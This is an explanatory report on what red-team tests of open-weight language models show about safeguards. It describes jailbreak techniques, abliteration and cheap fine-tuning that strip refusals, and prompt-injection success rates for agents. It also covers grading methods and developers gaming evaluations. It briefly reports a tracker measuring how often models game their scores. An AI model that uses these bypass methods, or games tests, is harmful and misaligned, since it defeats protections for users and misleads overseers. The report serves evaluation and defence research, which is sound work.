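# What red-team evaluations of open-weight models can and cannot show about safeguards

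## Open weights, safeguards and red-team tests

In a red-team evaluation of a language model, evaluators act as adversaries who try to get the model's help with something harmful. They record whether its safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop it from giving that help, work. Government institutes, companies and academic groups run these tests on closed models, which the public can reach only through a company's app or programming interface, and on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The same result supports different conclusions in the two cases because someone who has the parameters can modify the model as well as send it requests.

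### What a download permits

A language model is a large mathematical function that turns input text into output text. Its weights are the billions of numbers in that function, which training gradually adjusts. The same weights encode facts, skills and the tendency to decline certain requests. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model without further help from the developer.

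The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, ranks models by how much access outsiders have to them. The least accessible are models that outsiders cannot use at all. Next come models that people can use through an app, then models that other people's software can query, then models that customers can train further on the company's own servers. Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are more accessible than these, and fully open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code, are the most accessible. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the distinction matters little for misuse because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

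Most reasons for wanting the weights are innocent. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. A small team can adapt it to a minority language that a large company has no commercial reason to serve. The model also stays the same for as long as the user wants, because no provider can change or retire it, as AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Weak or absent refusals can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation. The safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its forensic work as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

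Nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month at the time of the paper's count. A hosting site can delete its copy, which hinders casual users but does not remove copies people have already downloaded. A developer can also publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

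The developer also cannot monitor how people use open weights after release. CBS News reported that Anthropic had found people using Claude, its closed model, in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. These steps all depended on the requests passing through a system that Anthropic runs. A developer of open weights can look for indirect signs, such as altered copies on public sites or patterns of abuse on comparable hosted services. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend both in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* but acknowledge that neither closes the gap in visibility. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM series of open-weight models.

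This makes testing before release unusually important. Some developers now allow more time for it by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Safeguards inside and outside the model

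Suppose a user asks a chat assistant to write an email that poses as his grandmother's bank and asks for her password. The model may refuse because its training has made a refusal likely. This is a model-level safeguard, which is encoded in the weights. Or a separate program may scan the conversation, detect the fraud and block the request before it reaches the model. This is a system-level safeguard, added by whoever hosts the model. The user sees a refusal either way and usually cannot tell which safeguard caused it.

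When someone downloads a model and runs it themselves, the company's scanning program, usage monitoring, identity checks and power to close accounts no longer apply. The model's trained refusals are part of the downloaded file. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is well worth doing for honest users, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filter off. AISI judges that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse the refusal training too.

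The same open-weight model can run with safeguards on its developer's service and without them on a private machine, and a test result applies only to the setup tested. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no filters added. In the safeguard tests, it ran the American closed models with the same system-level safeguards that the public encounters. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's own interface might produce different results. The comparison is fair for showing what a member of the public can get out of each model, but it is a poor guide to which company does better refusal training, because the closed models had safeguards outside their weights and GLM-5.2 had none.

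In practice, closed models share some of the risks of open ones. Some companies let customers train a closed model further through a paid service, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override safeguards that way too. Thieves could also steal closed weights, though no confirmed public case was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Jailbreaks and tampering

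There are two kinds of attack on safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of wording or framing a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. For instance, attackers have translated requests into languages that the training data barely covered, or split a harmful task into pieces that each look innocuous. Jailbreaks do not change the model's weights, so they work on closed models as well as open ones.

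Tampering changes the model itself. The attacker trains it further, removes some of its parameters, or alters its internal activity while it runs, either to suppress refusals or to add a harmful skill. One popular method, called abliteration, removes the refusal behaviour and leaves most of the model's other behaviour intact. Tampering need not be hostile. A business can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by training it on ordinary, harmless data.

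One person can tamper with a model's safeguards on behalf of many. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources close to those of a model developer. They add that the tiers interact. A professional team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user can then download and use without a jailbreak. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". Many of these are presumably variants of the same few models, but the search results show that a person who wants a stripped model seldom has to make one.

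### Three questions that reports run together

When a headline calls an open-weight model unsafe, it may be answering any of these:

1. How easily can someone misuse the model by prompting alone?
2. What does it cost to remove the model's safeguards?
3. What can the model do for a malicious user once the safeguards are gone?

Evaluators need different tests to learn whether prompts can get past a model's safeguards, how much effort it takes to remove them, and what the model can do without them. The index that Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026) covers only prompting. It combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests refusals against common adversarial techniques. To measure the effort of removal, evaluators have to tamper with the model and record the work involved. To learn what the model can do without safeguards,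 they need to test the capabilities of a version that no longer refuses. OpenAI attempted this in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for testing open models with and without their safeguards.

Press coverage tends to merge the three. The CBS News article describes a jailbreak of an open-weight Kimi model by the security firm Mindgard and the spread of abliterated models, and treats both as problems with open weights, though only abliteration requires access to the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. This is a narrow finding about prompting. When CAISI gave the same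 model openly malicious cyber requests, it refused most of them, even under a public jailbreak, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop software exploits with no stated malicious purpose. Whether GLM-5.2 refuses therefore depends on the request, and neither finding shows how hard its refusals would be to remove.

A hypothetical model, Larch, illustrates the difference between resisting jailbreaks and resisting further training (all its numbers are invented). Evaluators send Larch 200 harmful requests, first plainly and then under 30 known jailbreaks, and even the most effective jailbreak gets harmful answers to only 4 of them. A newspaper could truthfully call Larch one of the hardest open models to jailbreak. An engineer then rents a machine for an afternoon, spends 60 dollars on further training, and gets answers to 195 of the requests. That sum is realistic, since Casper and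 colleagues observe that even a model which resists thousands of steps of further training may be overcome in minutes, for tens of dollars. The earlier figure of 4 in 200 was correct, but it measured only Larch's resistance to prompting.

The jailbreak results alone don't show whether the stripped Larch is a cause for concern, because the 4 in 200 and the 60 dollars could be the same whether the model is good or bad at hacking. If it completes 3 of 50 difficult hacking tasks, fewer than tools that have been public for years, it will attempt anything but succeed at little, and the release has added almost nothing to what attackers already had. If it completes 35 of the 50, more than any other model available without safeguards, the release has serious consequences.

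Larch could also have been easy to jailbreak but harmless. If its developer had removed the relevant material from the training data, so that the model never learned the dangerous subject, it might agree to every request but give useless answers. It would then score very poorly on a test that counts refusals, even though its lack of knowledge is a real protection. Evaluators would have to measure what the model can do to detect that protection.

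### Why a pass under prompting sets no ceiling

The relation between prompting and tampering comes down to a simple inequality. Let T be the set of prompts that the evaluators tried, P the set of all prompts that anyone could write, and W the set of everything that a holder of the weights can do. W includes P, because the holder can always leave the model unaltered and type. If H stands for the most harmful help obtainable with a given set of options, then

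H(T) ≤ H(P) ≤ H(W)

since adding options can never lower the maximum. A bad result in the test passes along the whole chain: if one of the evaluators' prompts drew out dangerous help, a person with the weights can get at least that much. A good result does not pass along at all. A low H(T) is compatible with any value of H(W), however high.

More careful prompting can narrow the gap between T and P but never close it, because no evaluator can try every possible prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. Prompting can neither narrow nor measure the gap between P and W, which exists only for people with access to the weights. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2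 as a lower bound.

The largest open models need expensive hardware to run and more to retrain, so not every attacker can tamper with them. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of tampered frontier models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. This is right about individuals, but the inequality describes attackers collectively. Once a capable group has published a copy without the safeguards, other people need only somewhere to run it, which may be a rented cloud account. Tampering sometimes damages a model and makes it less useful to the attacker, but he still has the original file, so his best option is never worse than it was before.

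A pass is still useful evidence, because the original model's refusals matter for the many potential misusers who have neither the skill nor the motive to alter the model or look for an altered copy. A failure is weaker evidence than it may seem if the answers were wrong or freely available in any library. A pass cannot show the worst harm that a release makes possible. To assess that, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for analysis of the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning, which is further training with harmful intent.

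Tests of that kind raise the lower bound on what attackers could extract from a model, but some of their advocates claim more for them. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what attackers could extract. This is true only if the evaluators tampered at least as hard as any later attacker will. Che and colleagues base their approach on structural engineering, where designers make a building withstand several times the load they expect. Engineers can estimate that load in advance, but the evaluator of an open-weight model has to guess at the skill, money and patience of everyone who will ever have a copy.

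## How a prompt-based safeguard test is run and published

CAISI described its test of GLM-5.2 in enough detail for a reader to follow it from the download to the results. Z.ai released the weights on June 16, 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on July 8. The weights had been available to download for three weeks by then, so the findings came too late to affect the release, though they could still inform users and other governments.

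The safeguard test is one part of a wider assessment. CAISI also ranked the model's capabilities and measured how easily an outsider can hijack it while it works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task.

### Preparing the model

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. Choices made at this step can change the results. CAISI used a compressed copy of the model, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. It also used the settings Z.ai recommends, including the system prompt, which is the instructions the host places before every conversation.

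A badly configured model can perform worse than it should. CAISI therefore repeated two of Z.ai's published benchmarks, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics, and reproduced the scores. It could not check refusals the same way because Z.ai had reported no safeguard benchmark results. Nothing suggests that CAISI's installation was faulty, but a fault that made the model refuse less often without lowering its science or mathematics scores would have been hard to notice.

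For comparison, CAISI ran two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, in the same way and without filters. It also tested four American closed models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, through cloud services, with the same filters that apply to public users.

### Three sets of requests

CAISI sent the models three different kinds of request and did not measure all of them in the same way.

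| Test | Requests | What CAISI measured | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber | 30 single messages, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose | Share of answers graded as full compliance, with and without a jailbreak | Refused most, with or without the jailbreak |
| Sensitive biology | A private set of selected questions | Share of answers graded as full compliance, with and without a jailbreak | Answered more than the American models and less than the other Chinese models |
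| Exploit development | 10 tasks with no overtly malicious framing | Messages completed before the model refused or a filter blocked it, up to 300 | Never refused |

The 30 cyber requests cover activities such as planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. CAISI gave each one an explicit bad purpose because defenders and attackers both have reasons to ask for help with many cyber tasks. A security engineer, for example, may need a working exploit to convince her employer that a flaw is serious. Once a request mentions breaking into somebody else's network, refusal is plainly the right response, and the evaluators don't have to argue about each case. But this means the test mostly measures whether a model reacts to stated bad intent, which a real attacker has no reason to state.

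CAISI sent these requests first plainly and then with a jailbreak. It had 30 public jailbreaks and reported results for the most effective one on each model. This best-single-prompt rate is the share of requests a model answers under the one jailbreak that works best on it across the whole set of requests. The rates for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 may therefore come from different jailbreaks. This is a fair way to compare the models, since an attacker would also pick whatever works on the model he is attacking.

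CAISI keeps the biology questions private and describes them only as a selection of sensitive ones. Secrecy prevents developers from training their models on the test and keeps a list of dangerous questions out of circulation. But outsiders cannot judge whether answering a given question would help someone make a weapon or whether the question only touches on an uncomfortable subject. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but did not check their accuracy.

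The exploit tasks come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In each task, the model receives a flawed copy of the engine and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI used 10 of these tasks for its safeguard test. The model works through a task over up to 300 messages, so a refusal can come at the start or partway through, when a filter detects what the model is building. CAISI therefore counted messages for these tasks rather than answers.

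### What CAISI found

CAISI calls GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security mixed. The model did well on the openly malicious cyber requests and appeared harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers to the cyber requests less detailed. It held back more on biology than the other Chinese models but still answered much more often than the American models. It also worked on every exploit task to the end.

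The exploit result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive hacking when nobody mentions a malicious purpose. That is accurate, but professional software testers would want this help, and a model that refused all ten tasks would be useless to them. Whether the result counts as a failure depends on how much damage attackers could do with the exploits, so the model's skill matters as well as whether it complies. GLM-5.2 was less skilled here than the leading closed models. It earned 21.4% of the available credit across ExploitBench, about half of GPT-5.5's 40.7%.

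With only 30 requests, the results are imprecise, because each request moves the compliance rate by more than three percentage points. Suppose a model refused all 30, and treat them as a random sample of the malicious cyber requests that people might send. If the model's true compliance rate is p, the chance of seeing no compliance is (1 − p)³⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 9.5%. A model with a perfect score could therefore still help with nearly one such request in ten. By the same calculation, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the 10 exploit tasks, could have a true refusal rate of up to about 26% on such tasks. These samples are large enough to support the broad contrast between "refused most" and "refused none", but too small to establish a difference of a few points between two models.

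CAISI calls its results "a lower bound" because it tried to misuse the models only by prompting them and did not test versions with their trained refusals removed. This caveat applies less to the closed models in the comparison, because users cannot change their weights. CAISI's figures therefore probably understate how much more help a determined user could get from GLM-5.2 than from its American rivals.

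### Why SaferAI saw no refusals

The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that the same model refused no hacking or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's test. Someone who saw only that article would think the model had no working safeguards, whereas CAISI's chart of malicious cyber requests, seen alone, would suggest it had good ones.

The two tests used different requests. SaferAI accessed the model through Z.ai's public interface, whereas CAISI ran the weights itself.

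The choice of requests probably explains most of the disagreement. On hacking there may be little disagreement, since CAISI also saw no refusals when it set technical tasks without a malicious framing. The gap is between the results on SaferAI's tasks and those on CAISI's 30 openly malicious messages. The explanation is less clear for biology. CAISI's results imply that GLM-5.2 refused some of the sensitive questions, because it answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models did. Dual-use tasks have legitimate uses by definition, so they may be less likely to prompt refusals than questions CAISI picked for their sensitivity.

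An evaluator who combines different kinds of request into one figure can move that figure a long way without any change in the model. Suppose that a model refuses 90% of openly malicious requests and 0% of technical tasks with no stated purpose (the 90% is invented). If w is the share of malicious requests in the test, the overall refusal rate is

R = 0.9w + 0 × (1 − w) = 0.9w

A test with 30 malicious requests and 10 technical tasks gives 67.5%, while one with 10 malicious requests and 30 technical tasks gives 22.5%. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because the evaluator chose a different w. Reporting results separately for each kind of request, as CAISI did, avoids this problem.

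Hosting could also have affected the results, but it is an unlikely explanation here. A company's own service can add filters to the refusals a model has learned, so we would expect at least as many refusals through Z.ai's interface as on CAISI's bare servers. SaferAI found no refusals. Either Z.ai's interface had no filter that covered these tasks, or the filter let them through. CAISI's method could not have revealed this. Some other feature of the service, such as a different system prompt, might still have made the model more compliant. Testing this would require sending the same requests to both versions and comparing the answers.

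### How filters distort a comparison of models

Hosting matters much more in CAISI's comparison between GLM-5.2 and the American models. If a model refuses a share r of harmful requests by itself, and a filter catches a share f of those that the model would have answered, then the user finds this share blocked:

B = r + (1 − r)f

In a hypothetical example, a closed model refuses 60% of requests and a filter catches seven-eighths of the rest, so 95% are blocked overall. An open-weight model with no filter refuses 75%. The open-weight model looks much worse, although its developer did a better job of training it to refuse. The overall block rate alone is not enough to work out how often a model itself refuses.

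CAISI could have shown how much of the American models' lead comes from their training and how much from the filters around them. For its capability tests, it had access to versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off, and it could have sent the 30 cyber requests and the biology questions to those versions too.

The way evaluators reach a model also affects how long a result stays valid. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the same GLM-5.2 weights next year and repeat CAISI's test, provided CAISI shares the requests. A result from a company's interface applies only to the model, filters and instructions the company was running at the time. The company can change any of these without telling anyone, so a later evaluator who gets a different result may not know why.

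### Where the results are directly useful

A business that hosts an open-weight model unchanged gets the same model that CAISI tested. For example, an insurance company might install GLM-5.2 on its own servers as a staff assistant, with Z.ai's recommended settings and no filter. CAISI's results suggest that the assistant will refuse most openly malicious hacking requests, including those that use a jailbreak from the internet. They also suggest that it will write an exploit for anyone who asks in neutral terms and will discuss sensitive biology more freely than an American closed model. Most of the company's employees will never try to alter the weights, and few of them could, so the model's default behaviour matters more to the company than the worst an expert could make it do.

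The insurer can act on these findings, for example by putting a filter in front of the model. Casper and colleagues point to Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard, filters that those companies released alongside their open-weight models. A filter wouldn't affect an outsider running his own copy of GLM-5.2, but the insurer isn't responsible for him. The insurer would need to test again if it rewrote the system prompt or trained the model on its own documents, since either change could affect the refusals.

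CAISI's comparison of the Chinese models with each other is also sounder than its comparison of them with the American models. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 all ran without added filters, so f is zero for each and the differences in their results come from the models themselves. A buyer who has already decided to host an open-weight model can, with few reservations, use these results to choose one.

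### The safety indexes of December 2026

Two organisations have begun to publish safety rankings of many models at once, so the choice of request sets and hosting now matters to a much larger audience. Artificial Analysis launched its index on December 1, 2026, with nearly the same hosting rule as CAISI. It tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open-weight models locally without any safety classifiers, so the same caution applies to its comparisons between open and closed models.

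Artificial Analysis says this arrangement simulates how a motivated actor could engage with each model. This is reasonable for closed models. For open-weight models, it simulates only the actor's first step, which is to leave out the filter. The index does not include the next step, which would be to remove the trained refusals or download a copy from which someone else has removed them.

A model that refused everything would come first in a plain count of refusals, so Artificial Analysis also sends harmless requests about the same types of harm and rewards the model for answering them. The final score is a weighted average in which refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones. To use invented figures, suppose it counts twice as much. A model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests but answers only 60% of the harmless ones would score (2 × 95 + 60) / 3, or about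 83. A model that refuses 85% and answers 95% would score about 88, despite giving more harmful help. The score is a sensible way to choose an office assistant but is less suitable for judging the danger of a release, because refusing harmless requests lowers a model's score without making its harmful answers any worse.

Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, leaving out areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. Requests like CAISI's 30 malicious messages fit that rule, but a neutral request to build an exploit for a flaw that already has a patch probably does not, because defenders make such requests too. A model that behaved like GLM-5.2 could therefore do well on the cyber part of the index and still help with every exploit task it was given. Artificial Analysis describes this version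 as a starting point and plans to cover more nuanced harms later.

The AI security company Gray Swan instead compares how models behave as autonomous agents, and open-weight models fared worst on its tracker, according to Whitehead's (2026) *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives some of the figures behind this finding. In one test, attackers planted instructions in a prompt to change how the system behaved. They succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model. The highest rates were 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, both from companies known for releasing open weights.

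These very large differences matter for a business that plans to let an agent read its email, but they have little to do with deliberate misuse by the person who runs the model. The usual victim of planted instructions is the user, whose agent follows somebody else's instructions. A criminal who runs his own copy of Nemotron doesn't need to hijack it, because he already writes its instructions. The 94.3% figure does not measure the share of harmful requests that Nemotron will answer.

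The tracker now covers 17 criteria, and the ranking of the models changes from one criterion to another. One criterion measures how often a model games its score instead of doing the assigned task. According to Fakti, closed models had both the best result (0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and the worst (62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash). Open models may be less safe on the tracker as a whole, but the overall pattern is a poor guide to results on any single criterion.

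### What developers report themselves

Outside evaluators can test only some released models, and usually only after the weights are public. For most open-weight models, the developer's technical report is the main account of testing before release. Casper and colleagues reviewed these reports to see which safety measures they mention.

The review covers the most-downloaded model from each of ten organisations. These organisations had the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of October 15, 2025, among those that had released a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model, that year. Where several sizes of a model shared one report, the review treated them as a family. The list includes Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Each organisation appears only once, so a second popular model from Alibaba, for instance, would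 not have been included.

The reviewers looked for five measures and recorded how much space each received in each report, from no mention to a dedicated section or paper. Six of the ten developers described some effort to keep harmful material out of the training data, although the descriptions in Qwen3's and Gemma 3's reports were at most three sentences long. Only OpenAI reported tests in which evaluators tampered with the model, and it devoted a separate paper to them. None of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or tracing copies and altered versions after release. The review also covered image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes, and none of their developers reported tampering tests either.

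The review measures disclosure, and Casper and colleagues note that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They also did not judge the quality of the work, so a thorough test and a superficial one could receive the same mark. They offer three possible reasons for the gaps: developers may not use these measures, may use them without saying so, or may lack methods that work. The last explanation is plausible for tamper-resistant training, where independent testers have repeatedly broken the defences. It is less convincing for tampering tests, which are worth running even if they do not protect the model. OpenAI showed that a developer can run them before a release and publish the results. The lack of standard procedures makes results hard to compare, but it is a weak reason to publish nothing.

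A developer that reports only prompting results has an incentive to do well on prompting alone. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests may encourage developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A company can train its model to refuse the usual test questions and the best-known jailbreaks, then publish a high refusal rate, even if a few minutes of further training would undo that training. Outsiders can correct this by running their own tests on the weights, but Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their models in good faith, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

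The review stops in October 2025, so it is uncertain whether developers now report more. Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five measures, and CAISI found that the company still published no results on safeguard benchmarks when it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. But two months later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. The company had trained this model specifically to find security flaws, and it gave the model's skill at finding and exploiting them as the reason for the delay.

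This was a staged release, which none of the ten developers in the review had reported. A two-week delay is better than none, but it is a different measure from a tampering test. Security partners can learn a great deal by using a model, but somebody has to try to remove its safeguards to find out how easily they can be removed.

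## How a model's answers are graded

Almost every figure from a safeguard test is based on a grader's decisions about whether each answer amounts to harmful compliance. The grader may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of answers that the grader counts as harmful compliance, or the share of requests that led to such an answer. Different graders can produce very different rates from the same answers.

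A single verdict can merge whether the model refused, how detailed its answer is, and whether the answer is correct. Suppose a user asks how to open his neighbour's safe. If the model replies only "Opening a safe takes patience", it has not refused, but it has told him nothing. If it writes ten precise steps for a dial lock when the safe has a keypad, the answer is detailed but useless. To help him get in, the answer must also be correct for this safe.

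### Searching for refusal phrases

The simplest grader is a program that searches the model's answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" and records a successful attack if it finds none. This takes little computation and always gives the same result for the same text. But the program doesn't compare the answer with the request, so it can count an irrelevant answer as a successful attack. It can also miss harmful answers, because a model may refuse at first and then, in the second paragraph, do what the user asked, as Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) note in *FORTRESS*.

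*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares a keyword grader and GPT-4 with the majority vote of three experts on 100 answers. The keyword grader misclassified 53.2% of the answers that the experts considered unsuccessful jailbreaks, and GPT-4 misclassified 4.8%. Each missed 13.2% of the successful ones. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, reviewed 37 jailbreak papers and found that keyword matching was both the most common grading method and the most error-prone. Many of the high success rates in older papers are therefore probably inflated.

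### A language model as judge

The usual replacement is a second language model. Evaluators give it the request, the answer and written instructions, and it returns a yes or no or a score. One widely used set of instructions, StrongREJECT, asks whether the model refused, how specific its answer was and how convincing it was. If r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are the ratings for specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, the score is

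z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625. Under the instructions, an answer with no specific help counts as a refusal, so the remark about patience would score 0. The judge must also note any errors, but it doesn't rate correctness separately and can mark down only the mistakes it detects, so confident steps for the wrong lock could still score close to 1.

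Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of grader matters. They tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They graded the answers by keyword matching, with a classifier (a model trained to give each answer a risk score), and with Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. When Qwen3-30B was the grader, they counted a score above 0.5 as a successful attack. Each percentage below covers all three models, or 150 cases.

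| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating the request into a language with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Wrapping the request in layers of fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Rewording the request with persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to keyword matching and the least successful according to the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues found out why when they read Vicuna's 50 final answers. Of these, 31 only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, the model returned a sentence describing such a letter. The sentence contained no refusal phrase, so the keyword grader counted it as a success.

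The classifier passed far more of the translation answers than the Qwen3 judge did, but it passed none of the fiction answers, so the table doesn't support a simple ranking of graders from lenient to strict.

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used no attack. They sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, unchanged, at the software's default randomness setting, and counted a request as a success if the grader passed at least one of the answers. The success rate was 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the Qwen3 judge. Some of the answers were incoherent text containing words from the request. When the answers were read informally by hand, the rate was about 42%.

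With a hundred answers per request, a grader has a hundred chances to wrongly flag one as harmful, which helps explain the perfect score under keyword matching. But the extra answers also had a real effect. The same model had scored 0% under all three graders when it gave one answer per request, so the 42% suggests that a model can refuse at first and still give harmful help if someone keeps asking.

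Changing the number of attempts could also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, according to the Qwen3 judge, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially beat the fiction attack by 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one and gave the fiction attack five answers per request instead of one, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%.

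Nguyen and colleagues did not check the Qwen3 judge's figures against independent human labels, so these figures can't be treated as ground truth either. The persuasion result needs particular caution because the same Qwen3 model also wrote that attack's prompts. The low figure for translation is easier to believe because the answers show what went wrong.

### How often judges are wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked four judges against 596 answers that people had labelled. Recall is the share of harmful answers that a judge flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. A classifier built for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835. Three small chat models, given brief instructions, had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65.

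Dividing a judge's recall by its precision shows how much it overcounts or undercounts harmful answers. For every 100 harmful answers, the classifier would flag about 117 answers as harmful and the worst chat model about 7. The comparison favored the classifier because the answers came from a set made to validate it, and Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions. Larger chat models may do much better, but evaluators need to check this before relying on one.

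A grader's accuracy depends on its method as well as its underlying model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published graders on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. The best, JADES, splits the request into smaller questions, scores the answer to each and combines the scores according to their importance. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and wrongly marked 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. Graders that ask for a single overall verdict did worse.

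Overall accuracy can hide how often a grader counts failed jailbreaks as successes. In Mu's second set, only 73 of 330 answers were successful jailbreaks, so a grader that labeled every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench grader, which gives a single verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it flagged as successful jailbreaks were failures.

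The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which collected 6,642 human labels and found that four judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. However, the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and left the answers that judges are most likely to get wrong. The result is compatible with Mu's, since a judge can agree with people on nine answers in ten overall and still be poor at separating real successes from convincing failures.

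Those hard cases matter most when an attack generates many answers and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, because such an attack tends to select the judge's mistakes. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before they corrected for answers wrongly flagged as harmful, and the lowest afterwards.

### What a small error rate does to the result

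Suppose a judge grades 100 answers, 10 of which are harmful. It catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, which is close to GPT-4's performance in the 100-answer comparison above. On average, it flags 9 of the 10 harmful answers and 4.5 of the 90 harmless ones. The measured attack success rate is therefore 13.5% when the true rate is 10%, and a third of the flags are false.

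In general, if h is the true share of harmful answers, t the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = th + f(1 − h)

With the keyword grader's error rates from the same comparison, the reported rate for these 100 answers would be about 57%.

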